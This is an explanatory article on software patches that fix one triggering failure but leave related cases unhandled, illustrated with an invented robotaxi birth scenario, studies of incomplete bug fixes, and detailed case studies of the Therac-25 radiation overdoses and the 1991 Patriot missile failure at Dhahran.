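# Software patches that fix one failure and leave related cases unhandled in safety-critical control systems

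## What a software patch can leave out

A safety-critical control system is a combination of hardware and software that can injure people if it acts wrongly or fails to act. Radiation therapy machines, aircraft and driverless cars all depend on such systems. When one fails in service, engineers usually correct the failure with a patch, which is a limited change to software already in use. A patch can work as intended and still leave people exposed to the danger that prompted it.

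In an invented example, a passenger gives birth in a driverless taxi, which continues to the address she booked and waits for her to get out. The operator's engineers write a patch that detects labour from the cabin cameras and microphones and sends the taxi to the nearest hospital. They test it with recordings of women in labour, the taxi changes course every time, and the operator installs the patch across the fleet. Another passenger later goes into labour, and the taxi turns towards a hospital, but the baby is born when it is still ten minutes away. The software has no rule for a birth on the way. Labour is over, so the condition that sent the taxi to the hospital no longer holds, and depending on how the engineers wrote the rule, the taxi may go back to its original destination with a newborn on board.

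Passengers have given birth in robotaxis at least twice, in Phoenix and in San Francisco, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*. Har's *A San Francisco woman just gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi* (2025) reports that in the San Francisco case, in December 2025, support staff at the operator, Waymo, noticed "unusual activity" in the cabin, called the rider and alerted 911, and that the car reached the hospital before the emergency services did.

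### From sensor reading to action

A control system works in a loop. Sensors measure a physical process, software uses the measurements to estimate the state of the process, a decision rule picks an action, and motors, valves or brakes carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, draws the loop with a controller, its control actions, the controlled process and the feedback from that process. In the taxi, the process is the car's movement through traffic, and the controller is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car without a human.

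The estimate matters most for patches because the software acts on the situation as its variables represent it, and a fact that no variable represents cannot change the action. The unpatched taxi had variables for its position, speed, surrounding traffic and the state of its doors, but none for its passenger's health. The microphones may have picked up every sound of the birth, but no rule connected those sounds to the steering. The patch adds one variable, whether a passenger is in labour, and one rule that uses it. A trained neural network would probably supply the variable's value, but everything downstream of it works as before.

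Engineers distinguish an accident from the hazard that precedes it. Thomas defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that leads to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. The state is a hazard whatever caused it. In the invented example, the hazard is that the taxi continues an ordinary trip while someone inside needs urgent medical care. This description doesn't mention labour because labour is only one possible cause.

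The triggering failure is the incident or defect that a patch was written to correct, here the first birth. The failure class is all the situations that can produce the same hazard, including the first birth, a heart attack, a severe allergic reaction and a newborn who is not breathing. A patch that corrects the triggering failure but not the rest of its failure class is an incomplete fix. Kim, Sinha and colleagues (2010) use a similar idea on a smaller scale in *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes*, where they call a fix incomplete when a related manifestation of the bug remains. A regression is behaviour that was correct before a change and is wrong after it. Some researchers also call a fix incomplete if it introduces new faults, but new faults and unhandled cases require different checks, so it helps to distinguish them.

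In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) express this distinction mathematically. In slightly simplified notation, let T be the set of all inputs that trigger a bug. Engineers typically start with one member of T, the input from the failure report. The patched program handles some subset C of T correctly, called the coverage of the fix. The patch may also introduce wrong behaviour on a set N of inputs outside T, called the disruption. An ideal fix has C = T and N = ∅.

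One example comes from Rhino, a JavaScript interpreter. Rhino lacked support for a special method that should run whenever a script calls a method that does not exist. The programmer's first patch added the support but excluded one mode of calling, with a comment admitting that he did not know what to do there, so some cases that triggered the bug remained unfixed. His second patch covered all of those cases but failed the project's regression tests, which check that a change has not broken behaviour that was previously correct. The third patch fixed every case without breaking the earlier behaviour. The final change was fewer than 100 lines long and took three months to get right.

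T is still narrower than a failure class. T contains the inputs that violate one stated condition in one program, while a failure class covers every route to the hazard, including faults in other components and situations that nobody wrote a condition for. Suppose the condition is that a taxi with a passenger in labour drives to a hospital. Even if the patch satisfied this condition on every trip, with C equal to T, the taxi would still take a passenger having a heart attack to the booked address.

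### Four ways a patch falls short

Much of the detailed evidence on bad patches concerns security flaws in open-source software, where outsiders can read the successive patches. Attackers search deliberately for cases a patch missed, whereas in control systems on the road or in hospitals, those cases turn up through ordinary use. Programmers make similar enough mistakes in both settings for the evidence to be relevant to control systems.

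**The same fault remains elsewhere in the code.** The taxi's engineers patch the routine for private trips and forget a separate routine for shared trips. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 faulty fixes in the Linux kernel and found that neglecting similar modules was one of three common root causes. In one case, developers corrected a fault in several file systems but missed another, tmpfs. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, describe three functions in a single source file that all leaked information because they did not clear a piece of memory before using it. It took three patches to add nearly the same line to each. *ContraFix* (2026) reports the same problem in automated repair, where a machine-generated patch guarded the function in the failure report but not sibling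 functions that update the same data.

**Another cause leads to the same hazard.** The taxi recognises labour but still gives a passenger with a heart attack an ordinary trip. In such cases the code may contain no second copy of the fault, so a search for similar lines will not help. Liu and colleagues trace some of their Linux cases to developers who worked from the visible symptom of a crash and misread its cause. Qi and colleagues describe a case in which developers capped a count in the Linux file system XFS to prevent an overflow, an error in which a number exceeds the space reserved for it. The program stored the count as a signed number, so some very large values could be read as negative and fall below the cap. The complete fix followed 18 days later.

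A programmer can work out every value that a count can take, but nobody can work out every situation a car might meet on a city street. As Waymo expanded to 15 US cities, its cars kept running into unexpected situations that they had no script to handle, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Engineers can't list every case in the failure class for such a system, so they have to describe the class by its hazard instead.

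**The patch does not cover a later stage of the event.** The taxi has a rule for labour but none for the minutes after the birth. An event like this has stages, each with its own dangers, but the failure report may describe only the stage at which somebody noticed a problem. Liu and colleagues have no root-cause category for this, though one of their cases comes close. In that case, a Linux patch dealt with the event but neglected the clean-up. It introduced new data structures and did not release all the resources it had taken, which opened a new way to make the system unusable.

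Reviewers can easily miss this kind of gap because every line they read may be correct. The car also keeps operating without the missing rule, because the software falls back on its default behaviour and treats the taxi's passenger as it would a healthy one.

**The patch conflicts with an existing function.** The passenger presses the pull-over button to meet an ambulance, but the new rule keeps the taxi driving towards the hospital. This is a regression, because the button worked before the patch. In a Linux example from Qi and colleagues, a developer added a check on network device names that accepted only a return value of zero as success. Any value of zero or above meant success, so the patched kernel rejected most valid names. *ContraFix* describes a repair that blocked an attack through malformed headers but also rejected legal headers that ran over several lines. A conflict deserves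 particular attention before release because it can endanger people who were safe under the old software.

### Why engineers write patches narrowly

Developers usually base a patch on evidence from one incident. Qi and colleagues note that vulnerability reports often identify a single path of attack, so developers patch that path and discover the others in later analysis. Testing tends to be similarly narrow. Gu and colleagues write that programmers usually rerun the program with the input that caused the failure and move on to the next task if no error appears.

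A wrong fix can also pass a test based only on the symptom. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, which omitted the brackets around certain denominators and so changed the formula's meaning. The correct fix widened a faulty type check. An incorrect fix left the check unchanged and simplified the formula beforehand, so the reported case never reached the check. Both fixes passed a test that checked only whether the output differed from the known wrong output. Similarly, the taxi engineers' recordings showed labour, so their tests could confirm that the taxi responds to labour but could not show what it does afterwards.

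Urgency also makes patches narrower. Qi and colleagues list pressure for rapid incident response among the factors behind fixes that needed several patches. An operator whose taxi has just failed to respond to a birth wants a fix deployed within a week, and a team can write a rule for labour alone in that time.

Engineers also want to change as little as possible, because a change can affect more than the edited lines. *Change Impact Graphs* describes how these effects spread through a system and can cause sudden failures in parts that nobody touched. Developers also generally prefer small changes because they can review and undo each one separately. This practice need not leave anything out, since a team can make a broad correction through a series of small changes, provided that it finishes the series.

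There are good reasons to release a narrow patch. A larger change touches more functions, so it has more chances to break one and testers have more combinations to try. Qi and colleagues point out that a full fix may take days or months, while a workaround reduces the risk at once and tends to interfere less with normal operation. They cite Chamilo, an online learning platform with a flaw that let attackers upload harmful files and run commands on the server. The developers first restricted how browsers treated risky files and blocked direct access to the upload directories. These changes gave users some protection until a proper upload filter came 16 days later.

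Gu and colleagues propose a way to order rival fixes. One fix is better than another if it covers every triggering input that the other covers and introduces no fault that the other avoids. This rule does not rank a narrow patch that covers little and breaks nothing against a broad one that covers much more and breaks something. To choose between them, engineers have to estimate from thin data how often each leftover case and each new fault will occur, and how badly people will be hurt.

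Broad rules have drawbacks too. Robotaxi companies often require remote staff to call 911 when a passenger does not respond, whatever the reason. That rule covers a large part of the failure class in the invented example, but it also applies to passengers who have fallen asleep. Austin recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, the Los Angeles Times reported, and only about 3% of these calls end with a trip to hospital. The rest occupy crews that someone else may need. Still, a broad rule does not always require a large change to the driving software. Passing an unclear situation to a person may take less new code than a labour detector, and it covers more causes.

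It can be right to release the labour patch first, because it helps the passenger who goes into labour next week, but this is only a reason to do it first. Qi and colleagues treat the workaround as temporary and the formal fix as final. If the taxi operator closes its failure report as soon as it has installed the labour patch, nobody is responsible for asking about the heart attack, the pull-over button or the newborn.

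## Therac-25: radiation overdoses that continued after each fix

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), modified the machines after the second accident, but three more overdoses followed. AECL then told clinics to disable an editing key, and a sixth patient was overdosed after that.

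No official body investigated the accidents. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the sequence of events from lawsuits, letters and government files. Their account of the faulty code relies on what AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and they warn that this account leaves some questions open.

### Two kinds of beam

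The Therac-25 gave two kinds of treatment from one electron beam. For shallow tumours it used the electrons directly, and magnets swept the narrow beam across the treatment area to reduce it to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours it fired the electrons at a target, which converted them to X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-ray beam but absorbed much of it, so X-ray mode needed about 100 times as much electron current as electron mode.

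A rotating turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. In a third position, called field light, a mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would strike. Nobody expected a beam in that position, so it had no ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose. The hazard was that the high-current beam could reach a patient without the target and filter in its path. Anything that could cause this belonged to the same class of failure, whether it was a broken switch, a programming error or an unlucky keystroke.

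AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked dangerous actions unless certain conditions were met. On the Therac-25, AECL used software for many of these functions and did not include all of the Therac-20's safety hardware. AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. The analysts assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode, but did not justify either number.

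### Hamilton, 1985: a fix for a suspected switch

The first patient was burned in Marietta, Georgia, in June 1985. When the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could have caused such an injury, AECL's engineers told him it could not. Seven weeks later, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed the "P" key to proceed, which was standard practice after a pause, and did so three more times with the same result. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads of absorbed radiation, compared with around 200 in a normal single dose.

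AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, but its engineers suspected one of the three microswitches that reported the turntable's position to the computer as a 3-bit signal. They found that an error in one bit could make the position ambiguous, and that a locking plunger could extend when the turntable was well out of place. They redesigned the signal so that it stayed correct if any one switch failed, and changed the software to check that the turntable was moving when it should be.

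These were real weaknesses, but AECL had no good evidence that they had caused the overdose. It told the FDA that it could not be sure of the exact cause, and its quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the switch were inconclusive. Even so, AECL told hospitals that the new design had reduced the hazard rate by a factor of at least 100,000.

In *Medical Devices*, Leveson could only guess at the basis for this figure. A microswitch typically has a failure probability of about 10⁻⁵, and AECL may have multiplied that by the failure probabilities of other interlocks. For example, if a dangerous reading once required one switch to fail and now requires two independent failures, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵, its probability falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰, an improvement of five orders of magnitude. This improvement would apply only to accidents that begin with a failed switch.

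For rare and separate causes, the total probability of an overdose is roughly the sum of the probabilities for each cause:

P(overdose) ≈ P(switch) + P(software) + P(other causes)

Cutting the risk of switch failure by a factor of 100,000 does not reduce the other risks. If switches and software had each accounted for half the risk, the redesign would have cut the total by about half. If software caused the Hamilton overdose, as Leveson and Turner think probable, the redesign may have barely reduced the actual danger.

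AECL's claim of improved safety also made the next accident harder to recognise. AECL modified the machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985, and that December a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. Looking for a cause, the staff considered the slots in the machine's blocking trays and X-rayed the patient's heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the staff had not believed it was an overdose because of the improvement AECL had claimed. AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the damage. Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years had involved a similar probability estimate, which had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen.

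In September 1985 a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had already recommended that AECL make a broader correction by adding a potentiometer, a sensor that would verify the turntable's position independently of the computer. In November Canada's radiation regulator asked for an independent interlock and for dose-rate malfunctions to end the treatment, so that operators could no longer press "P" to continue. AECL did not install the interlock but reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

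### Tyler, 1986: an edit made too quickly

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, returned to the bottom of the screen and turned on the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain, and displayed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested. She pressed "P", and the machine fired again while the patient was trying to get up for help. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads. The ion chambers had shown a low dose because the radiation had overloaded them.

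AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the Malfunction 54 message. The clinic resumed treatments on 7 April, and four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient. Both men died. After the second accident, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they reproduced the message, and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the prescription.

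The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which two concurrent tasks happen to act. Here, one task handled the keyboard while another prepared the machine, and they communicated through shared variables. Leveson and Turner describe the sequence, which in simplified form ran as follows:

1. The operator entered "x" and moved to the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte variable and set a flag to show that data entry was complete.
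2. The data-entry routine read one byte, loaded the settings for an X-ray beam and began to adjust the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. Within those eight seconds, the operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom. The keyboard task updated the stored mode and the screen.
4. A separate task read the other byte and put the turntable in the electron position.
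5. The data-entry routine missed the edit. It called a delay routine once for each magnet, and the delay routine looked for edits only while a second flag was set. But the delay routine cleared that flag at the end of its first run, so it ignored any edit made while the remaining magnets were moving.
6. When the magnets were ready, the program checked the first flag. It still showed that data entry was complete, because the cursor had once reached the bottom of the screen, so the program moved to the next phase and never reread the mode.

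The beam was now set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, while the screen displayed the corrected prescription. The software apparently did not check whether the beam settings matched the turntable position.

AECL's correction had two parts. The program would clear the second flag only after all the magnets were set, so that it could detect an edit throughout the eight seconds. A new variable would record whether the cursor had left the bottom line, and if it had, the program would stay in the data-entry phase. With only the first part, the program could still have treated an unfinished edit as finished.

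On 15 April, four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL told clinics to disable the cursor-up key until it could change the software. They were to remove the key's cap and hold its switch contacts open with electrical tape. This blocked the edit that had started the race, but an operator who made a mistake would have to reset the machine and retype the whole prescription. The FDA objected that AECL had described neither the defect nor the danger, so a busy clinic had little reason to accept the inconvenience.

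Other editing keys also had problems. In early 1987 an FDA official noted that if an operator typed the beam-on command and then pressed the down arrow, right arrow or line feed before confirming it, the machine could treat that key as the confirmation and start the exposure.

The Therac-20 contained the same race condition as the Therac-25, which makes it close to a controlled comparison. At the University of Chicago, the machine's fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students started using it. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced these failures to unusual editing sequences that triggered the same bug. The bug had killed two people in Tyler, but it was only a nuisance in Chicago because independent circuits on the Therac-20 stopped the beam from turning on.

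### Yakima, 1987: a counter that returned to zero

On 17 January 1987, a patient at Yakima was due to receive 86 rads in total. An operator had taken two low-dose film exposures and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable back for treatment, and switched on the beam. The machine paused, and he pressed "P" to proceed. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested a dose of 4,000 to 5,000 rads for each of the two attempts, so the patient, who died that April, may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

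The fault was in the phase after data entry. While the machine prepared for treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, each time adding one to a variable called Class3. This variable was used only to determine whether another task checked the turntable's position. The task skipped the check if Class3 was zero. For any other value, it checked the position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong.

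Class3 occupied one byte, or eight binary digits, and could hold only the values from 0 to 255. In binary, 255 is 11111111. Adding one gives 100000000, which has nine digits, and the byte keeps only the last eight, all zeros. If the counter starts at zero, it therefore runs like this:

| Pass through Set-Up Test | Value of Class3 | Turntable check |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | Runs |
| 255 | 255 | Runs |
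| 256 | 0 | Skipped |
| 257 | 1 | Runs |
| 512 | 0 | Skipped |

The overdose occurred because the operator pressed "set" at the moment the counter returned to zero. The program found no recorded fault and allowed the treatment to proceed with the turntable still in the field-light position.

Such a fault is hard to find by trial, as a rough calculation shows. The software started its tasks every tenth of a second. If Set-Up Test ran once in each cycle, the counter would reach zero every 25.6 seconds and stay there for a tenth of a second. Someone who pressed "set" at random would hit that moment about once in 256 attempts and would need about 180 attempts for an even chance of seeing the failure. The exact odds depend on timing details that AECL's description leaves unclear. Investigators at Yakima failed to reproduce the fault and found it only by examining the software. AECL's correction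 was to have the program set Class3 to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

Correcting the Tyler race could not have prevented the Yakima accident. The correction made the program detect edits during data entry, but the Yakima operator had entered a correct prescription and the program had already finished data entry. Taping over the cursor-up key would not have helped either. The two faults led to the same hazard, but they shared no line of code that a programmer could have corrected to fix both.

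AECL's quality assurance manager nevertheless said that the hardware and software changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the Yakima overdose. These changes went beyond the race correction, and AECL had not yet installed them. One was a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, but it took its signal from the ion chambers, and the turntable's field-light position had none in place. Another change may have justified his claim, but the FDA was not satisfied with the plan and, three weeks after the accident, told AECL to add a hardware interlock for the turntable.

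Edward Miller of the FDA thought that the Yakima fault had probably also caused the accident at Hamilton, and that the switch redesign had not really solved the problem. Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation, since nobody can establish which faults caused the Marietta, Hamilton and first Yakima overdoses. If Miller was right, AECL had corrected the wrong component and left the actual fault in place for another 18 months.

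### What the corrective plan added

AECL's first corrective plan, in June 1986, had six items. The fifth and final revision, in July 1987, included corrections for the Tyler and Yakima faults and 23 other changes to the software. Any interruption related to dose measurement would now end the treatment, and the operator would have to re-enter all the settings before restarting. The most important additions were devices that could stop the beam whatever the software did.

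The corrective plan for the Therac-25 included an independent single-pulse shutdown circuit, which acted after one high reading. The old software had waited for three in a row, which took 300 milliseconds. Another interlock used the bending magnet to confirm that the target and filter were in place whenever the machine was in X-ray mode. The plan also called for interlocks to keep the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions, and it added the potentiometer that the Hamilton consultant had recommended almost two years earlier.

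An interlock that blocks the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position can cover a class of failures because it tests the physical condition that makes the beam dangerous, regardless of why the turntable is there. It would have worked against the overflowing counter, and it would also work against a broken motor or an undiscovered bug. Engineers have to identify the dangerous state and measure it reliably, but they don't have to list every way the machine could reach it.

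The Therac-25 needed more than one hardware safety device. At Tyler, the turntable was in a permitted position, but that position was dangerous in combination with the X-ray beam settings. A check for the field-light position would have missed this. The magnet interlock addressed that combination, and the pulse circuit could limit the dose if both position checks failed. Hardware designs can also contain errors. When the FDA reviewed AECL's turntable interlock in April 1987, it found that the description had confused high and low signals, and it questioned the reliability of the potentiometer design.

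The safety analysis for the final plan showed that safety still depended heavily on software. An outside consultant inspected the code that controlled beam scanning and energy selection and found no path that would make it act incorrectly, but the code was too complex for the inspection to give high confidence in its reliability. AECL decided to add computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

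### Removing bugs and guarding against the hazard

Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not make the Therac-25 safe, because complex software will always contain another bug. The record supports this, since by February 1987 the FDA knew of at least two more software problems. The software misread editing keys, and it tended to replace some low doses with preset values without telling the operator. Miller later wrote that the FDA could not say with absolute certainty that all the dangerous bugs were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

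The second death at Tyler is a strong reason to correct a known bug immediately. The same operator, making the same edit, triggered the same fault three weeks after the first accident. Nobody understood the fault at the time, but if someone had found it in March, covering one key with tape would probably have saved the second patient. Leveson and Turner record no further overdose from that fault after the April letter. Waiting for a complete solution would have left the fault in place for more than a year, since the final plan did not come until July 1987 and AECL expected some of the additional hardware to take until mid-1989.

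The Therac-20 shows another reason to remove bugs even where an interlock works. Its circuits protected patients so well that the race condition blew fuses for years without anyone identifying it. AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which had the same bug but lacked those circuits. If someone had investigated the blown fuses earlier, AECL might have learned of the bug before it injured anyone.

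This is consistent with Leveson and Turner's objection to the assumption that correcting one bug will prevent future accidents. AECL's switch redesign shows the danger of that assumption, because the company made a huge safety claim based on an unconfirmed diagnosis and the staff at Yakima trusted the claim.

Clinics could also stop using the machine while the work continued. In February 1987, US and Canadian regulators told AECL to recommend that clinics stop routine treatment until AECL had made broader corrections, and that recommendation lasted until August. Stopping protected patients from undiscovered bugs, but it also took away a treatment that some of them needed. The FDA therefore allowed treatment in individual cases where the patient's need outweighed the risk, provided that clinics used extreme caution.

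## Patriot at Dhahran: a timing correction applied in only part of the code

On the evening of 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that the US Army was using as a barracks, killing 28 soldiers and injuring about 100. A Patriot battery, a unit that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them, was protecting the nearby air base but did not fire at the Scud. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated for Congress, concluded in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that an inaccurate time calculation had made the radar look in the wrong place.

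Five months later, the computer scientist Robert Skeel reported in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that programmers had recently written a more accurate time conversion but had not inserted it everywhere the program needed it. GAO does not mention this. If Skeel is right, the Patriot correction was worse than AECL's fixes to the Therac-25, which left other faults as they were, because it made a harmless fault elsewhere in the code dangerous.

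### Where the radar looked next

The Patriot's radar first searched the sky with its whole beam. When it detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer calculated the region where a Scud should appear next, called the range gate, and the system ignored everything outside it. If the system found the object inside the gate, it confirmed the object as a Scud and kept tracking it with the same calculation. If the gate was empty, it treated the first detection as a false alarm (Saǧlam, 2016, *Deadly Round-Off Error*).

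In simplified form, the prediction was:

next position = last position + velocity × time elapsed

A Scud travels about 2,000 metres per second, so an error of 0.1 seconds in the elapsed time moves the gate by about 200 metres. The Patriot's designers had planned for slower aircraft and cruise missiles, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and for a mobile battery that would run for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, the Army generally put batteries in permanent positions, and some ran for much longer.

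### One tenth in binary

The Patriot's clock started at zero when the crew switched the system on, and counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its digits run 0.000110011001100… without end, and the computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits. Skeel inferred that the program kept 23 digits after the point:

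0.00011001100110011001100

This number is 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. Over 100 hours the error grows as follows:

- Error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095367 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Accumulated error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 ≈ 0.3433 seconds

The program later converted the result to a 48-bit number, but the extra digits could not restore accuracy that the multiplication had already lost.

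GAO's table gives the same 0.3433 seconds, and its errors for shorter running times also fit the formula. The table puts the shift of the range gate after 100 hours at 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. But elsewhere in the report GAO gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would produce a shift of 575 metres. GAO probably used a higher speed for the table. An Army history, *The Patriot Air Defense System*, puts the Scud's speed at about six times the speed of sound, which is close to 2,000 metres per second.

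| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) | Shift as share of range gate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 | 250% |

The last column extrapolates from Israeli field data, which showed a shift of 20% after eight hours. Officials at the Patriot Project Office, the Army office that maintained the software, told GAO that the system would not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50% at about 20 hours whichever speed is correct. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, about five times as long.

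### Two errors that had cancelled

The range gate depended on the time between two radar detections, but the 0.3433-second error was in the time since the crew switched the system on. The usual explanation, given in *Fundamentals of Computing* (2024) for example, is that a tiny rounding error accumulated over 100 hours, which is therefore incomplete. *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) quotes an engineer, Martyn Thomas, who had read GAO's account and could not see why the system needed to keep time over 100 hours to work out how far away a missile was.

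Skeel had seen the same difficulty. If the program converts both times in the same way, both are slow by almost the same amount, and the error disappears when it subtracts one from the other. Suppose that a battery has been on for exactly 100 hours and detects an object twice, one second apart. (The real interval may have been different, but the size of the error hardly depends on it.) Before the partial correction, the old conversion handles both detections:

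360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds

The remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres. After the partial correction, the program uses the accurate conversion for the later detection and the old one for the earlier detection:

360,001.0000 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds

The program now calculates that the Scud has travelled for 1.3433 seconds instead of one. At the speed implied by GAO's figures, this places the gate 687 metres too far along the path. With the accurate conversion in both places, the result would again be 1.0000 seconds.

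The general case shows why running time matters. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true times of the two detections since start-up, and let ε be 2⁻²⁰, the relative error in the stored tenth. Then:

- Old conversion for both: (1 − ε)t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) − ε(t₂ − t₁)
- New conversion for t₂ only: t₂ − (1 − ε)t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + εt₁

The error in the first line depends on the short gap between detections and stays negligible however long the battery runs, while the error in the second line depends on t₁, the total time since start-up.

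The partial correction fell short in two ways. The programmers left the same fault elsewhere in the code, and they caused a regression, because elapsed times that had been accurate became inaccurate. When Linux developers corrected one of three functions that leaked memory contents, they removed one leak and made the other two no worse. At Dhahran, according to Skeel's account, the battery would have tracked the Scud better without the improved conversion.

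Ordinary checks could easily have missed the problem. The new routine was correct, so a programmer reviewing only that routine would have found nothing wrong. A ten-minute test would have produced a shift of about one metre. According to Skeel, the calculation occurred in about half a dozen places in 20-year-old assembly code. Saǧlam adds that the program had over a million lines and that in 1990 the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had assessed and incorporated one change for intercepting Scuds in less than a week. Software tools can help find every use of a changed routine, but somebody also has to recognise that all the uses must change together.

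### How well the evidence supports this

Several kinds of evidence indicate that the timing fault existed. GAO's investigators examined the assembly programs and some of the machine instructions that caused the inaccuracy, and repeated key calculations to check the Army's correction. The Israeli recordings showed the range gate moving in practice.

The evidence that this fault let the Scud through is strong but indirect. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided not to use portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), Army investigators concluded that the software was the most likely cause, but that nobody would ever know for certain. The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* mentions two early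 alternatives. One was that the warehouse's location and the path of the debris explained the lack of a response. The other was that the Scud was tumbling and so fell outside the limits for engagement. Neither explains the failure as well as GAO's account of the software does, because a battery that had run for five times the limit should have failed to track even a Scud in steady flight.

However, Skeel appears to be the only source for the partial correction. He attributes it to "further inquiries" and does not name the people he asked. Saǧlam repeats the account on Skeel's authority. *Disasters due to rounding error*, a short summary, recommends Skeel's article as fuller than GAO's report but offers no new evidence. GAO had access to the code and the people who maintained it, but its report does not mention a new conversion routine or explain why an error in the time since start-up affected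 the time between detections.

The arithmetic supports part of Skeel's account. A consistent conversion error would have moved the gate by millimetres, so it cannot have produced the 20% shift in the Israeli data. Some part of the program must have compared times on two different scales. But the arithmetic does not show how the mismatch arose. The original programmers could have introduced it in the 1970s, and it might have gone unnoticed because crews seldom ran the system for long and its targets were slower. If Skeel is right, the partial correction reached the Israeli batteries before 11 February 1991, when the Army received their data. That is possible, because the Patriot Project Office had been changing the software since August 1990. It made six modifications during the conflict, but GAO does not list what each version contained.

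GAO also does not explain how the final correction worked. It says only that the change "compensated for the inaccurate time calculation", so the programmers may have added the missing calls to the new routine or solved the problem another way. Even with accurate tracking, the battery might not have destroyed the Scud. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Two weeks in February

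The Army knew about the shift two weeks before the attack and had corrected software nine days before it:

- **11 February:** The Patriot Project Office receives the Israeli data.
- **16 February:** It releases a modified version of the software that allows longer running times.
- **21 February:** It sends users a message that "very long run times" can shift the range gate and that a software change is on its way.
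- **24 February:** The new software reaches Saudi Arabia. Saǧlam, drawing on press reports from 1991, writes that the tapes went to Riyadh and did not have the highest delivery priority.
- **25 February:** The Scud hits the barracks at 8:32 pm.
- **26 February:** The new software reaches Dhahran.

A crew could have removed the danger without new software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. Doing this every eight hours would have kept the shift from exceeding 20% and put the battery out of action for at most four and a half minutes a day. Installing a new version of the software meant shutting a battery down for one to two hours.

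Even a short restart carried some risk. The Department of Defense found that only one other Patriot battery was in range of the Scud and that it was not operational, so a restart at the wrong moment could have left no working battery. But the running time implies that the battery at Dhahran had been on since the afternoon of 21 February at the latest. It would then have passed the 20-hour limit by early afternoon on the 22nd and been unable to track a Scud for more than three days. Had the crew known this, they would easily have chosen 90 seconds without protection over three days without it.

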